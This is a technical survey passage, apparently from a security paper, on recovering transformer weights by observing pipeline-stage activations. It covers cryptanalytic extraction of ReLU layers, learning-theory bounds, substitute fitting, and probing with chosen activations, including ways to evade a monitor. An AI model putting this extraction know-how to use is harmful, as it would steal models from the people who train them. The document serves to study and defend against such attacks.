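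Chen and Fan say the Muse attack needs 1/n_c queries per parameter, where n_c is presumably the number of classes the model distinguishes. This fits the equation count for a linear layer, since each query returns one number per class and each number gives one equation. A linear layer with 2,048 outputs gives an observer 2,048 equations per token, so the observer needs 1/2,048 of a token per weight.

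Chen and Fan's own attack works even when the server returns only a class label. The client first finds an input on the border between two classes, where a tiny change to the final scores changes the label. It then uses this input to measure hidden values one at a time. Suppose a value of 4 is about to enter a ReLU. If the client subtracts 3 before the ReLU and adds 3 after it, the result is still 4. If it subtracts and adds 5 instead, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result becomes 5, which changes the scores and therefore the label. The client learns the hidden value by finding the shift at which the label starts to change.

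A client that knows the values on both sides of a linear layer has the same equations as a two-sided observer. Chen and Fan simplify these equations by forcing every ReLU output before the layer to zero and then adding a chosen value to one of them. Each output neuron's value then depends only on one weight and the bias, much as it does with Zhang and colleagues' chosen inputs. For convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across an image, Chen and Fan repeat the chosen value in a regular pattern to improve accuracy.

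They tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. It averaged 45.8 queries per parameter, or more than 500 million for the whole network. The average relative error was about 0.004% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. Most of this effort went into measuring hidden values through class labels. A pipeline observer receives the values at a stage's boundaries directly but has no comparable way to measure the values inside the stage.

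Later protocols made this kind of tampering detectable. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' defence, also called Muse, attaches authentication codes to the client's shares so that the server can reject altered ones. This made the online phase 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than in a comparable protocol without the protection. *SIMC*, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, reduced communication for common nonlinear functions by a factor of 28 to 33, according to Xu, Han and colleagues (2022). Their own protocol, *SIMC 2.0*, sped up the linear layers by up to 17.4 times. None of these checks would stop a passive observer in a pipeline, because such an observer alters nothing.

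Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) argue in *CRISP* that a client could learn the inputs and outputs of SIMC's nonlinear layers if an implementation reuses the encrypted circuits that compute them. The client would then also know what enters and leaves the linear layers in between, without having to alter any values. This is very close to the position of a two-sided observer. Their proposed protocol avoids the leak and reduces total communication by up to 94% compared with SIMC.

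To show the danger, they applied linear regression to a fully connected layer of a seven-layer image network. The mean squared error of the recovered weights and biases stayed below 0.0001. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it allows typical errors of up to 0.01, which could be as large as many of the weights. Their printed formulas also calculate the weights first and then average the residuals to get the bias, which is wrong unless the inputs average zero. This method gives a weight of 2.6 and a bias of 0.1 for y = 2x + 1 observed at x = 1 and x = 2. Solving for the weight and bias together gives the correct values from the same two observations.

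## ReLU layers and the inputs at which neurons switch

The feed-forward part of a transformer block has a nonlinearity between its matrices, so an observer can't recover them by solving one set of linear equations. ReLU is the easiest nonlinearity to work around, because it is linear on either side of zero. A ReLU would hinder the observer less if it came last, because the observer would then see each neuron's output. In the feed-forward part, another matrix follows it, so the observer sees only weighted sums of the hidden neurons' outputs.

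### When the ReLU outputs are visible

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the observer sees that the input (1, 1) produces 1, (2, 1) produces 3 and (1, 3) produces 0. ReLU doesn't alter positive values, so the first two observations give the linear equations w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 3, and the weights must be (2, −1). The third observation gives only an inequality, w₁ + 3w₂ ≤ 0. An observer who had just the first and third observations couldn't tell (2, −1) from (4, −3), because both fit.

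Recovering a neuron's d input weights therefore requires d independent activations for which the neuron is on. If it is on for a fraction q of tokens, the observer needs about d/q tokens to collect them. With 2,048 inputs, the observer needs about 4,096 tokens, or one micro-batch in the running example, for a neuron that is on half the time. For a neuron that is on for 1% of tokens, the observer needs about 205,000 tokens, or 50 micro-batches.

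The observer can use the same recordings for every neuron, so recovering the whole matrix takes as long as recovering the neuron that is on least often. A neuron that is on for one token in 10,000 would require about 20 million tokens. Until then, the observer could treat it as always off, and the copy would get that neuron's output wrong on only one token in 10,000.

This count assumes that the activations that turn a neuron on are as varied as the rest. A neuron that responds to one narrow topic may be on only for activations that resemble each other, so finding d independent ones would take longer. The inequalities from the other tokens can rule out some of the weights that fit the equations, but they don't determine the exact weights.

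The observer doesn't have to account for the symmetries of hidden neurons. Reordering or rescaling the neurons would change the visible outputs, because there is no second matrix to compensate.

### Finding where a hidden neuron switches

With a second matrix V, the layer computes y = V·ReLU(Ux + b) + c, where x and y are column vectors. Row j of U holds the input weights of neuron j, and column j of V holds its output weights. The observer sees x and y but none of the hidden values.

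The layer is linear as long as no neuron switches. The neurons that are on pass their values to V, and the others contribute nothing. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, is therefore constant within each region where the same neurons are on, and changes only where a neuron switches. An input that puts a neuron exactly at the boundary between off and on is called a critical point. An attacker who finds one can isolate that neuron from the others.

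Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this into a practical attack. They treat extraction as a form of codebreaking, in which the weights are the secret key and the attacker chooses inputs to learn about it. The two-neuron layer from earlier, with a second output added, is enough to show the steps:

y₁ = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

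y₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The attacker picks a line through the input space, say from (0, 2) to (3, 2), and measures the output and its slope at both ends. At (0, 2), y₁ is 5 and rises by 5 for each unit of x₁. At (3, 2), y₁ is 32 and rises by 11. The slopes differ, so at least one neuron must have switched in between.

If exactly one neuron switched, the graph of y₁ consists of two straight pieces. Extending them from the two ends gives the lines 5 + 5x₁ and 11x₁ − 1, which meet at x₁ = 1 with a value of 10. The attacker then tests the input (1, 2). The true output is also 10, so (1, 2) is a critical point. A different output would mean that several neurons had switched, and the attacker would split the interval and search each half. Several switches can also by chance give the output expected from a single switch, but Carlini and colleagues report that this doesn't occur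 in practice.

### Reading the weights from a change in slope

Next, the attacker measures the Jacobian on both sides of the critical point by changing one input at a time.

| Side of the critical point | Derivatives of y₁ | Derivatives of y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (5, 5) | (−2, −2) |
| Right | (11, 2) | (0, −3) |
| Right minus left | (6, −3) | (2, −1) |

Both rows of the difference are multiples of (2, −1), the first neuron's input weights. Both columns, (6, 2) and (−3, −1), are multiples of (3, 1), the same neuron's output weights. The second neuron is active on both sides, so its contribution cancels.

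The same happens in a layer of any size. Let uⱼ be the input weights of neuron j and vⱼ its output weights, both as columns. When the neuron is on, a small change δ in the input changes its value by uⱼᵀδ, which changes the output by vⱼuⱼᵀδ. The Jacobian is therefore the sum of vⱼuⱼᵀ over all the neurons that are on. If only neuron j switches between two regions, the two sums differ by a single term:

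J(on) − J(off) = vⱼuⱼᵀ

A matrix of this form has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one vector. It doesn't determine how the scale is split between uⱼ and vⱼ, but the split doesn't affect the output. The bias follows from the critical point, where the neuron's value before ReLU is zero. In the example, 2·1 − 1·2 + b = 0, so b is 0. If the layer also adds its input to its output, as transformer blocks do, this adds the same term to both Jacobians and cancels in the difference.

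Carlini and colleagues worked with networks that return a single number, so they had only one row of the difference. The ratios between its entries are the ratios between the neuron's input weights. Abad and colleagues derive the rank-one identity for networks with several outputs and any number of layers. In a deep network, the rows are multiples of a neuron's own input weights only if the neuron is in the first hidden layer, and the columns are multiples of its own output weights only if it is in the last. A layer with a single set of hidden neurons meets both conditions, so each switch reveals the neuron's input and output weights.

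### Determining which side is active

The difference between the Jacobians doesn't show on which side of the boundary the neuron is active. In the example, a neuron with the negated input weights (−2, 1) and the same output weights would produce the same change. The two candidates differ by a linear function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. A linear function has no folds, so studying more of this neuron's critical points doesn't help.

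The attacker can instead use the rest of the layer. After finding the second neuron, whose matrix has rows (5, 5) and (−2, −2), they can predict the Jacobian for each combination of the neurons' active sides. If the first neuron were on at the left and the second had its true orientation, the Jacobian there would have rows (−1, 8) and (−4, −1). The measured rows are (5, 5) and (−2, −2), which only the correct combination produces.

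Testing every combination of signs is hopeless for a large layer, since 8,192 neurons have 2⁸¹⁹² combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that avoids this search for a network's last hidden layer. The attacker calculates what each neuron would output with either sign. The network's output is a weighted sum of the correct candidates plus a bias, so the attacker can find the signs by solving a system of linear equations. On a test network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, this method recovered all the signs in about 19 seconds.

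A layer of the running example's size, with ReLU and output biases, would have 8,192 unknown signs and 2,048 unknown biases. Each input gives 2,048 equations, so five inputs would be enough in exact arithmetic. The method doesn't require the hidden layer to be narrower than its input. The signs stay ambiguous only if the rank-one matrices of some group of neurons sum to zero, which Stock and Gribonval's irreducibility condition excludes.

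### Extracting deep networks

Attacks so far have mostly targeted whole networks, where the attacker sees only the first layer's input and the last layer's output. Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters in under an hour. They used about 3 million (2^21.5) queries, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. A previous attack on a network of the same shape used 1.2 million queries, but its worst-case error was about 34.

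Carlini and colleagues attack networks with several hidden layers by recovering the first layer, calculating its outputs for any input they choose, and then attacking the second layer in the same way. The critical points they find may belong to any layer, so they must first sort the points by layer. They can identify those of a first-layer neuron because they all give the same weights, while those of a deeper neuron usually give inconsistent ones.

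From the second layer on, the attacker can't set a layer's inputs freely. Around half of the preceding neurons are off at any critical point, so the attacker can't recover the weights on their outputs from that point alone. The attacker has to combine partial results from several critical points of the same neuron.

Errors also grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' first implementation, an error of around 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. They reduced the error by predicting where a neuron's critical points should lie and searching nearby for the true ones. Each critical point found this way gives one equation for the neuron's weights, and solving these equations together lowered the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

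Finding the signs was the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. If a layer is no wider than its input, the attacker can often change one hidden neuron's value while holding the others fixed, and see which direction affects the output. In wider layers, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs, so their largest network with more than one hidden layer had only about 4,000 parameters.

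Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential search with a technique they call the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point, the attacker moves the input slightly in the direction that changes the target neuron most, then in the opposite direction. ReLU blocks the neuron's change on one side and lets it through on the other, so the output usually changes more on the active side. Changes in other neurons can hide this effect, so the attacker takes a majority vote over about 200 critical points.

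They tested their methods on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. They estimated that recovering all 2,048 signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The earlier approach would have required up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts per layer. However, the experiment started from the correct weights of every neuron up to scale and sign, so it shows that signs are no longer a barrier at this size but isn't a complete extraction of the network.

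Their measurements also show that an attacker has little control over deep layers. Small changes to the input could move the first hidden layer's output in about 127 of 256 independent directions, but the fourth layer's output in only 68 on average.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess a layer's width, starting from one neuron, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too high, some of the recovered neurons are artefacts that contribute nothing to the output. When the attacker recovers the next layer, the weights attached to these artefacts are zero, and counting the zeros gives the number of excess neurons.

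For the last hidden layer, the method fits the network's output as a weighted sum of the neurons found so far, allowing both signs for each neuron. When that layer had ten neurons, the error of the fit stayed above 0.0002 for guesses of fewer than ten neurons and fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at ten.

Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested. These included a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and a network that widens from 40 inputs to 50 and then 60 hidden neurons. Recovering the widening network took about six minutes and 6 million queries. In three of the ten runs in their main results, they supplied the correct signs instead of recovering them, but not for the widening network.

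Restricting what the network returns offers some protection. Carlini and colleagues expected returning only the most likely class to defeat their attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues later extracted ReLU networks with up to 100,000 parameters from class labels alone (*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, 2024), although the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A pipeline stage can't restrict its output because the next stage needs all of it.

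### What is easier with a single layer

An attacker who sees one layer's input and output avoids most of the problems that depth causes. All the critical points belong to the same hidden layer, so the attacker doesn't have to sort them by layer. The layer's input is fully known, so inactive neurons don't hide any weights and no errors carry over from earlier layers. The attacker can find the signs by solving linear equations. Participants who train a model together would probably know the layer's width, but if they didn't, the attacker could find it with the fit that Shen and colleagues use for the last hidden layer.

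Having many outputs also helps the attacker tell neurons apart. When the attacker crosses a neuron's boundary along a line, the slope of the output changes by a multiple of that neuron's output weights. With 2,048 outputs, this change identifies the neuron almost uniquely, so the attacker can check whether the neuron is already known and, if so, skip it before measuring the full Jacobians.

These advantages apply to a stage with one hidden layer. Observers on either side of a stage with several blocks, as in Pluralis-8B, would again be dealing with a deep network, though one with far more outputs than the networks in these experiments.

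### Precision

Measuring a slope requires subtracting two nearly equal outputs, which magnifies rounding errors. A longer step between the two inputs reduces this problem but may cross another neuron's boundary.

Abad and colleagues use the rank-one identity to reduce the error. Every row of the Jacobian difference is a noisy copy of the same input weights, up to scale. They combine the rows with a singular value decomposition, which finds the rank-one matrix closest to the measured difference. This requires no extra queries, because each query returns all the outputs.

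They compared this with Carlini and colleagues' single-output method on networks with 784 inputs and 8 or 32 hidden neurons. Both methods received the same estimated critical points. The tests simulated float64, float32 and float16, which hold about 16, 7 and 3 significant decimal digits. A neuron's error is the largest error in any of its weights or its bias, after scaling its input weights to length 1. The table gives the median error over the tested neurons for networks trained on handwritten digits.

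| Format | Usable switches | Error with one output | Error with all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 99% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| float32 | 97% | 0.0041 | 0.00082 |
| float16 | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In float32, using all the outputs made the result five times as accurate with about a quarter of the queries. In float16, the attack essentially failed. Only about one switch in 90 was usable, and even then the recovered input weights typically pointed about 50 degrees from the true ones with either method. On networks with random weights, combining the outputs reduced the typical angle from 42 to 18 degrees, but the recovered weights were still a poor copy.

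Abad and colleagues also tried lengthening each step until a test suggested that it had reached another boundary. This lowered the largest error to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64, but it made the results worse in float32 because around half of the steps that passed the test there had crossed a boundary.

A transformer layer has many more outputs to combine than these small networks, which should reduce the effect of rounding, but it also has far more boundaries. If each of 8,192 neurons were on for half of all inputs, independently of the others, about 4,096 would switch between two unrelated activations. The average gap between boundaries would then be about 1/4,000 of the distance between those activations, so only very short steps would fit between boundaries.

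### The cost of a wide hidden layer

In the running example, the attacker can't use sign tests that change one hidden neuron at a time, because 2,048 inputs can't control 8,192 hidden values independently. The attacker can still solve linear equations for the signs, but only after finding and measuring every neuron.

If all neurons were equally likely to be found, a random search would need about 79,000 critical points to find every one. Neurons that rarely switch would take longer. Measuring two Jacobians takes 2 × 2,049 inputs per neuron, or about 34 million for the whole layer.

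A ReLU layer of this size has 33.6 million weights and returns 2,048 numbers for each input. If each number gives one equation, about 16,400 inputs could be enough, judging only by the number of equations. The critical-point method uses roughly 2,000 times as many because each pair of slope measurements reveals only one input weight of one neuron. Even an attacker who could replace every training token in Pluralis-8B would have needed about four training steps of 8.4 million tokens each, and the weights would have changed between steps.

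The method also depends on ReLU being piecewise linear, which Carlini and colleagues call the only assumption fundamental to their work. Llama 3.2 1B uses a smooth nonlinearity, so its feed-forward layers have no critical points to find. Even with ReLU, a passive observer can't search along a line or take small steps around a chosen point. Recorded activations almost never lie exactly on a boundary, and there are usually many boundaries between any two of them.

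## Learning from training data instead of chosen inputs

A passive observer must use whatever activations training produces. In the two-neuron example, the two boundaries divide the inputs into four regions, and the layer is linear within each. An observer who knew which tokens fell in which region would need only three well-placed tokens per region to find that region's linear function. Comparing neighbouring regions would then reveal each neuron's weights, as in the critical-point attack.

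This method needs 2,049 tokens from the same region, and a layer of the running example's size has far too many regions for that. The boundaries of 8,192 neurons can divide a 2,048-dimensional space into a number of regions about 2,000 digits long, so two different tokens will hardly ever share one. The observer therefore has to estimate all the neurons together.

Learning theorists have studied this problem for networks with one hidden layer. They usually assume Gaussian inputs, meaning each number in the input is an independent draw from the same bell curve. They call a method efficient if the number of examples and the computing time it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

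### Recovery guarantees for random inputs

With Gaussian inputs, certain averages over the data reveal the weights. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, multiplying each input by the neuron's output and averaging the results gives half the neuron's input weights. With several neurons, these averages add up. The layer

y = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

gives ½·[3·(2, −1) + 5·(1, 1)] = (5.5, 1), which doesn't show how much each neuron contributed.

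Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, separate the neurons with more complicated averages. Averages of the output times products of two inputs usually identify the space that the neurons' input weights span. Products of three or four inputs then pick out the individual neurons within that space. This gives a rough estimate of the weights, which gradient descent refines. Up to factors of log d, the number of examples required is

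d · log(1/ε) · poly(k, λ),

where d is the number of inputs, k the number of hidden neurons, ε the permitted relative error and poly an unspecified polynomial. λ measures how close the neurons' input weights are to being linearly dependent. It is 1 at best, can grow exponentially with k, and is infinite if the weights are dependent.

The proof assumes a single, noise-free output and linearly independent input weights, so there can't be more hidden neurons than inputs. It also requires a smooth, homogeneous nonlinearity such as squared ReLU. Ordinary ReLU isn't smooth, so the paper's guarantee for it covers only the rough estimate, not the refinement. In tests with squared ReLU, five hidden neurons and 10 to 100 inputs, the number of examples needed to recover the weights to within 1% was roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

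A pipeline stage returns thousands of numbers per token, which can make the neurons much easier to separate. In the two-output example, let h₁ and h₂ be the values of the hidden neurons after ReLU. The outputs are y₁ = 3h₁ + 5h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − 2h₂, so 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 11h₁, which is zero whenever the first neuron is off. A mixture of both neurons is generally zero only when both are off, so an observer can recognise a combination that isolates one neuron by its many zeros. The observer can then solve linear equations for that neuron's input weights, as for a ReLU with a visible output.

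*Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff, 2018) uses such patterns of zeros to recover both weight matrices exactly, up to the order and scale of the neurons. The method first estimates the weights, then solves a set of linear equations to remove the remaining error. The number of examples it needs is polynomial in the numbers of inputs and outputs and in the condition numbers of the two matrices. The theorem doesn't specify the polynomial, so we can't use it to calculate how many tokens a particular layer would need. If the outputs contain random noise with mean zero, the method recovers the weights approximately.

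Exact recovery requires both matrices to have rank k, the number of hidden neurons, so there must be at least k inputs and k outputs. In the running example, a combination of the 2,048 outputs generally can't isolate one of the 8,192 hidden neurons, because it would have to cancel the other 8,191. A second method in the paper works with fewer outputs, but it still needs at least k inputs, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with k. For arbitrary inputs, even deciding whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output can fit the data is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

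| Premise | Result that needs it | Feed-forward part of Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian inputs | Zhong and colleagues; Bakshi and colleagues | Not met |
| At least as many inputs as hidden neurons | Zhong and colleagues; Bakshi and colleagues | Not met: 2,048 inputs, 8,192 neurons |
| At least as many outputs as hidden neurons | Bakshi and colleagues, for the efficient method | Not met: 2,048 outputs |
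| Smooth, homogeneous nonlinearity | Zhong and colleagues, for the full guarantee | Smooth but not homogeneous |
| Neurons that output exactly zero when off | Bakshi and colleagues | Not met |
| No noise | Zhong and colleagues; Bakshi and colleagues, for exact recovery | Met only approximately, because of rounding |

Bakshi and colleagues extend their result to Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, as long as they vary in every direction. The residual stream that Wang and colleagues measured met that condition. But tokens from the same text are not independent, and the rare, extreme activations that Wang and colleagues removed are not Gaussian.

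### Layers that are hard to learn

The requirement that input weights be linearly independent is more than a technical convenience. Consider four neurons that read two inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

This equals |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is 2 at (1, 1) and −2 at (1, −1). The output is positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. Either input alone gives no information about the sign of the output, so with Gaussian inputs, the product of y and any function that doesn't involve both x₁ and x₂ averages to zero. If these were two of 2,048 inputs, an observer relying on such averages would have to try about 2.1 million pairs.

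A computer can do that easily, but larger versions are impractical. A function of the same kind can use 4,096 neurons to combine 12 inputs, and there are about 10³¹ ways to choose 12 inputs from 2,048. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) uses such functions to prove a limit on gradient descent. When gradient descent minimises squared error, it uses the recorded outputs only to compute averages of the output times some function of the input. Methods restricted to approximate averages of this kind are called correlational statistical-query methods. For n inputs and m hidden neurons, the number of averages they need grows like n raised to a multiple of log m, unless the averages are extremely precise.

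This limit holds even without noise and for any substitute architecture, so using a wider substitute doesn't avoid it. It does not formally cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which processes examples individually or in small groups. Goel and colleagues note that an unconditional limit for that method would prove that P ≠ NP.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues proved a stronger limit in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020), with an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons instead of its logarithm. In their networks, neurons with positive and negative output weights cancel in all the simpler averages, including those that Zhong and colleagues' method relies on. This cancellation is impossible if all output weights are positive, and for that case the paper gives a method that doesn't require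 independent input weights. The method doesn't apply to transformers, whose output weights have both signs, and it is efficient only for up to roughly √(log d) neurons, where d is the number of inputs, or about three neurons with 2,048 inputs.

The obstacle in these results is the amount of computation required. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn the function, so an observer could record enough tokens and still have no practical way to find the weights.

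Limits based on cryptography apply to every efficient algorithm, not just those that use averages. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved that an efficient method for learning all ReLU networks with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs and noise-free outputs would solve a problem that underlies some proposed encryption schemes. They also showed that choosing the inputs doesn't help with some deeper networks, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. With one hidden layer, choosing the inputs makes a large difference, because an efficient algorithm can then learn any such ReLU network.

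*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves a similar limit for networks with one hidden layer when the learner cannot choose the inputs and the outputs contain a little Gaussian noise. If a well-known problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers, then no efficient method can reliably predict the outputs even slightly better than always guessing their average.

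Their hard networks compute a zigzag wave along one direction in the input space. For a network with 2,048 inputs, the wave repeats at least 90 times per unit of distance, so the outputs look random to an observer who has the direction even slightly wrong. Someone who could choose inputs along a line would see the zigzag almost immediately. The proof requires the number of hidden neurons to grow faster than √(d log d), where d is the number of inputs. This expression is about 125 for d = 2,048, and the running example has far more hidden neurons than that. The proof does not settle whether a method could succeed when the noise is exponentially small or absent.

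Neither the guarantees nor these limits settle the case of a trained feed-forward layer. The guarantees don't cover it, because its 8,192 sets of input weights have only 2,048 dimensions and so must be linearly dependent. The limits show that some layers of a given shape are hard, but nobody has shown that training produces such layers. Attackers who choose inputs have extracted trained networks with several hidden layers, although the worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every deep network.

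The two limits for correlational methods also use networks with a single output. If a second output weighted the four neurons above by 3, 1, 1 and 1, multiplying it by the inputs and averaging would give (1, 1), revealing both of them at once. A layer with 2,048 outputs, each a different combination of its neurons, is therefore unlikely to hide them all this way. Only experiments can settle whether an observer can recover a trained layer from ordinary data.

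### Fitting a substitute

The obvious approach is to train a substitute network on the recorded pairs until its outputs match, but training can get stuck when the substitute has the same width as the original. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, gradient descent from random weights in both layers did not converge, even though the target had only 10 inputs and five hidden neurons and 10,000 examples were available. Wider networks are often easier to train, and attacks on transformer blocks have used them, but their neurons don't correspond one to one with the original's.

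A low error on the recorded tokens doesn't mean the substitute has the right weights. One block of the running example has 60.8 million effective parameters, and each token provides 2,048 equations. Based on this count alone, the observer needs at least 29,700 tokens, or just over seven micro-batches. With a single micro-batch, a substitute could reproduce every recorded output and still compute a different function, so the observer should test it on tokens it wasn't trained on.

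Even on new tokens, the error needs a suitable baseline. If a transformer block adds a vector a tenth as long as its input x to produce its output y, a substitute that returns x unchanged has a squared error of only about 1% of y's squared length. The observer should instead compare the squared error with the squared length of the change that the block makes, y − x.

A linear map is another baseline. If a ReLU's input z follows a standard normal distribution, the best straight-line approximation to its output is z/2 + 0.4, which accounts for 73% of the output's variation. A linear map from the stage's inputs to its outputs could therefore fit fairly well without reproducing any of its neurons. The observer can calculate the best linear map by least squares, and the remaining error shows how much of the stage's behaviour depends on its nonlinear parts.

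UnSplit, the 2021 attack on split learning, shows how quickly a substitute's accuracy can fall with depth. Erdoğan and colleagues fitted substitutes to the client's outputs for sets of just ten images, without access to the images. The table gives the substitutes' accuracy at classifying new images from collections of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each collection has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%.

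| Layers held by the client | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 88% | 71% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

A two-sided observer has the inputs and can record far more than ten examples, so these figures probably understate what it could achieve. But depth would also be a problem if the observed stage had several blocks.

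Biswas and colleagues measured how many weights they recovered and how well the copies agreed with the originals. Their largest targets were two CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with 832 hidden neurons in four layers. They fitted the copies to the predicted labels of 20,000 images and measured agreement on another 10,000, which they also used to decide when to stop training. For comparison, they trained other copies on the labels alone, a technique called distillation.

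| Target | Neurons with recovered weight directions | Agreement | Agreement with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| Synthetic data, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 100% | 100% |

Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. With leaky ReLU, the attack had access to the true weights and found the weight directions of 97% of the neurons, but the copy disagreed with the original on about 40% of images. One likely reason is that only about 54% of the recovered directions had the right sign, little better than chance.

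By contrast, the synthetic classifier's copy agreed with the original on every test input, although the attack had recovered only about half the directions. In a separate run on the same classifier, refitting the output layer alone raised agreement from 14% to 100%. However, the first copy agreed with the original on only 43% of random inputs spread more widely than the data, so it was far from functionally equivalent.

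A predicted label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, while a pipeline observer receives 2,048 numbers per token, so the CIFAR-10 percentages are a poor guide to how well a substitute for a pipeline stage would work. They do show that the number of recovered directions and the agreement on test data can differ widely, so an experiment on pipeline stages should report both.

### Sending chosen activations

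An observer who can choose the layer's inputs can avoid some of the difficulties of ordinary data. They could send Gaussian activations, which satisfy the recovery guarantees' assumption about inputs, but the hidden layer would still be too wide for those guarantees. If the layer uses ReLU, they could also search for critical points.

Choosing inputs helps with attention too. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, recover a single attention head that returns one number per sequence. They first send one-token sequences, for which the output is just the value that the head assigns to that token. They then send two-token sequences. If the tokens' values are 2 and 10 and the output is 4, their attention weights must be 0.75 and 0.25. The difference between their attention scores is then ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, which gives one linear equation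 for the query-key product.

At width 2,048, the basic method needs about 4.2 million sequences. For a head of size 64, a faster version needs a number proportional to 64 × 2,048, or about 131,000. A passive observer also sees a few simple cases, because the first token of a text can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first. But each sequence provides only one case of each kind, and if every text begins with the same marker, the first tokens are all identical.

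Choosing the inputs interferes with training. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, note the same trade-off in attacks on split learning. In a pipeline, an observer who also controls the next stage can limit this interference by returning zero gradients for a probe, which keeps the probe out of the weight update. The model then learns from less real data, and a monitor could easily notice the zeros. More plausible gradients would be harder to notice but would change the weights.

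An attacker can reduce the interference by sending fewer probes per step, but then the attack takes longer, and the weights keep changing while it runs. If probes replaced 1% of the tokens in a run like Pluralis-8B, collecting the roughly 34 million responses that the critical-point method needs would take about 400 training steps. An attacker with one worker on each side of the stage shares only about 2,500 tokens per step with any one replica, and so would need around 13,500 steps.

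Checks on the distribution of activations could catch Gaussian probes but might miss slope measurements, which need only small changes to real activations. However, to measure slopes, the attacker would have to send thousands of nearly identical activations, which a monitor could detect by comparing messages.

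## How normalization changes what can be recovered

The attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer block each take as input a copy of the running activation that has been normalized to a standard size. Normalization isn't linear, so it complicates the recovery of the weights that follow it. The degree of complication depends mainly on whether the observer can see the vector before it is normalized.

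### What normalization removes

Llama models use root-mean-square normalization, or RMSNorm. For an activation x with d numbers, it computes

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √(ε + (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

LayerNorm, the main alternative, first subtracts the mean μ of the d numbers:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(ε + ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²)/d) + βᵢ.

The gains γ and biases β are learned. The constant ε, often 0.00001, prevents division by zero. The table shows both functions with gains of 1 and without biases or ε.

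| Input | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −5, 7) | (0.2, −1, 1.4) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) |
| (2, −10, 14) | (0.2, −1, 1.4) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) |
| (11, 5, 17) | (0.91, 0.42, 1.41) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) |

Doubling the input changes neither result, because both functions remove the vector's length. Adding 10 to every number changes the RMSNorm result but not the LayerNorm result, because LayerNorm also removes the mean. The constant ε makes the results depend very slightly on the length. With ε = 0.00001, the RMSNorm results in the first two rows differ by about 1.5 parts in 10 million, which is barely large enough to show up in 32-bit numbers.

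Before gains and biases, the d numbers that LayerNorm produces always add up to zero, so they vary in only d − 1 directions. If the next layer multiplies them by the weights (2, 3, 4), the weights (12, 13, 14) would give the same result, because the extra 10 multiplies a sum of zero. For each output of the next layer, the data therefore can't determine what constant has been added to all the weights, but that constant has no effect on the function.

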